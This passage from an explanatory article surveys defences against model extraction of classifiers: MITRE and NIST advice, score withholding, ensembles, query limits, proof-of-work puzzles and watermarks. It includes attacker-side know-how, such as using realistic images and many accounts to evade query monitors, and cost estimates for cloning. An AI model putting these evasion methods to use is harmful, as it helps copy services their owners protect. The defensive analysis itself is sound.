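### What MITRE and NIST advise

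In the July 2026 version of its catalogue, MITRE recommends that services return only the outputs their customers need. For classifiers, this may mean withholding the confidence scores or making them less precise. MITRE's stated aims are to make models harder to copy and adversarial examples harder to craft.

It cites no studies for this advice. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, withholding the scores hindered copying much more than rounding them did, except on CIFAR-10, where neither made much difference.

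MITRE also recommends ensembles, but as a defence against adversarial examples. It advises combining the predictions of models that differ in design or training, so that an example that fools one model doesn't decide the result. The entry doesn't mention copying and cites no studies. An operator who follows it will usually end up with a fixed combination of models, which an attacker can copy like any other classifier.

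In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) suggests defending against model extraction by limiting the number of queries, looking for suspicious ones, and designing systems that leak less through side channels such as electromagnetic signals. It warns that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get around these measures. Its advice on model extraction mentions neither ensembles nor altered scores. NIST cites a good deal of research on the attacks, but for the defences it refers readers only to two general guides on securing machine-learning systems.

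NIST also cautions that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it is designed to protect the training data. A company that uses it to protect customers' records therefore can't assume that it protects the classifier too. BDPL uses the same mathematics to protect the classifier instead.

### Defences that leave the answers alone

A service can also return accurate answers and try to stop the attacker another way. This spares honest customers the distorted scores, but most of these measures depend on knowing who is sending the queries.

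Tang and colleagues point out that an attacker can send realistic images to get past monitors that flag unusual queries, and can spread the queries over many accounts to get past monitors that track each user.

The service could instead apply one limit to the combined queries from all accounts, but honest customers would soon reach it together. MITRE recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas, applying them to verified users or devices, and watching for people who rotate accounts or use stolen ones. Strict identity checks make it harder to get extra accounts, but also harder for new customers to sign up.

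Defences that alter or coarsen the scores don't depend on identity in this way. ModelGuard-S, for example, keeps one set of stored answers for the whole service, so an attacker with a hundred accounts gets no better answers than one with a single account.

In a proof-of-work defence, the service releases an answer only after the user's computer has solved a puzzle. The puzzle takes many attempts to solve, but the service can check the solution almost instantly. In the version Tang and colleagues mention, the puzzles get harder for users who may be learning too much about the model.

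Suppose an ordinary customer's puzzle takes 0.1 seconds and a suspected attacker's takes 10 seconds. For 50,000 queries, the suspect would need 500,000 seconds, or almost six days on one processor. If the attacker split the queries over a hundred accounts and each one passed for a customer, the puzzles for the same queries would take less than an hour and a half. The puzzles would delay the attacker more than they would raise the cost, since even the full six days would cost only about $7 if renting a processor costs five cents an hour. Ten processors would finish the job in 14 hours.

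An owner can also train a watermark into the model without changing its answers to ordinary inputs. Extra accounts don't help the attacker avoid it, because a clone learns the mark from the model's answers. But the owner has to find the clone before testing it. A watermark would not have helped Proofpoint, because the researchers could study their copy and then send their emails without offering the copy to anyone.
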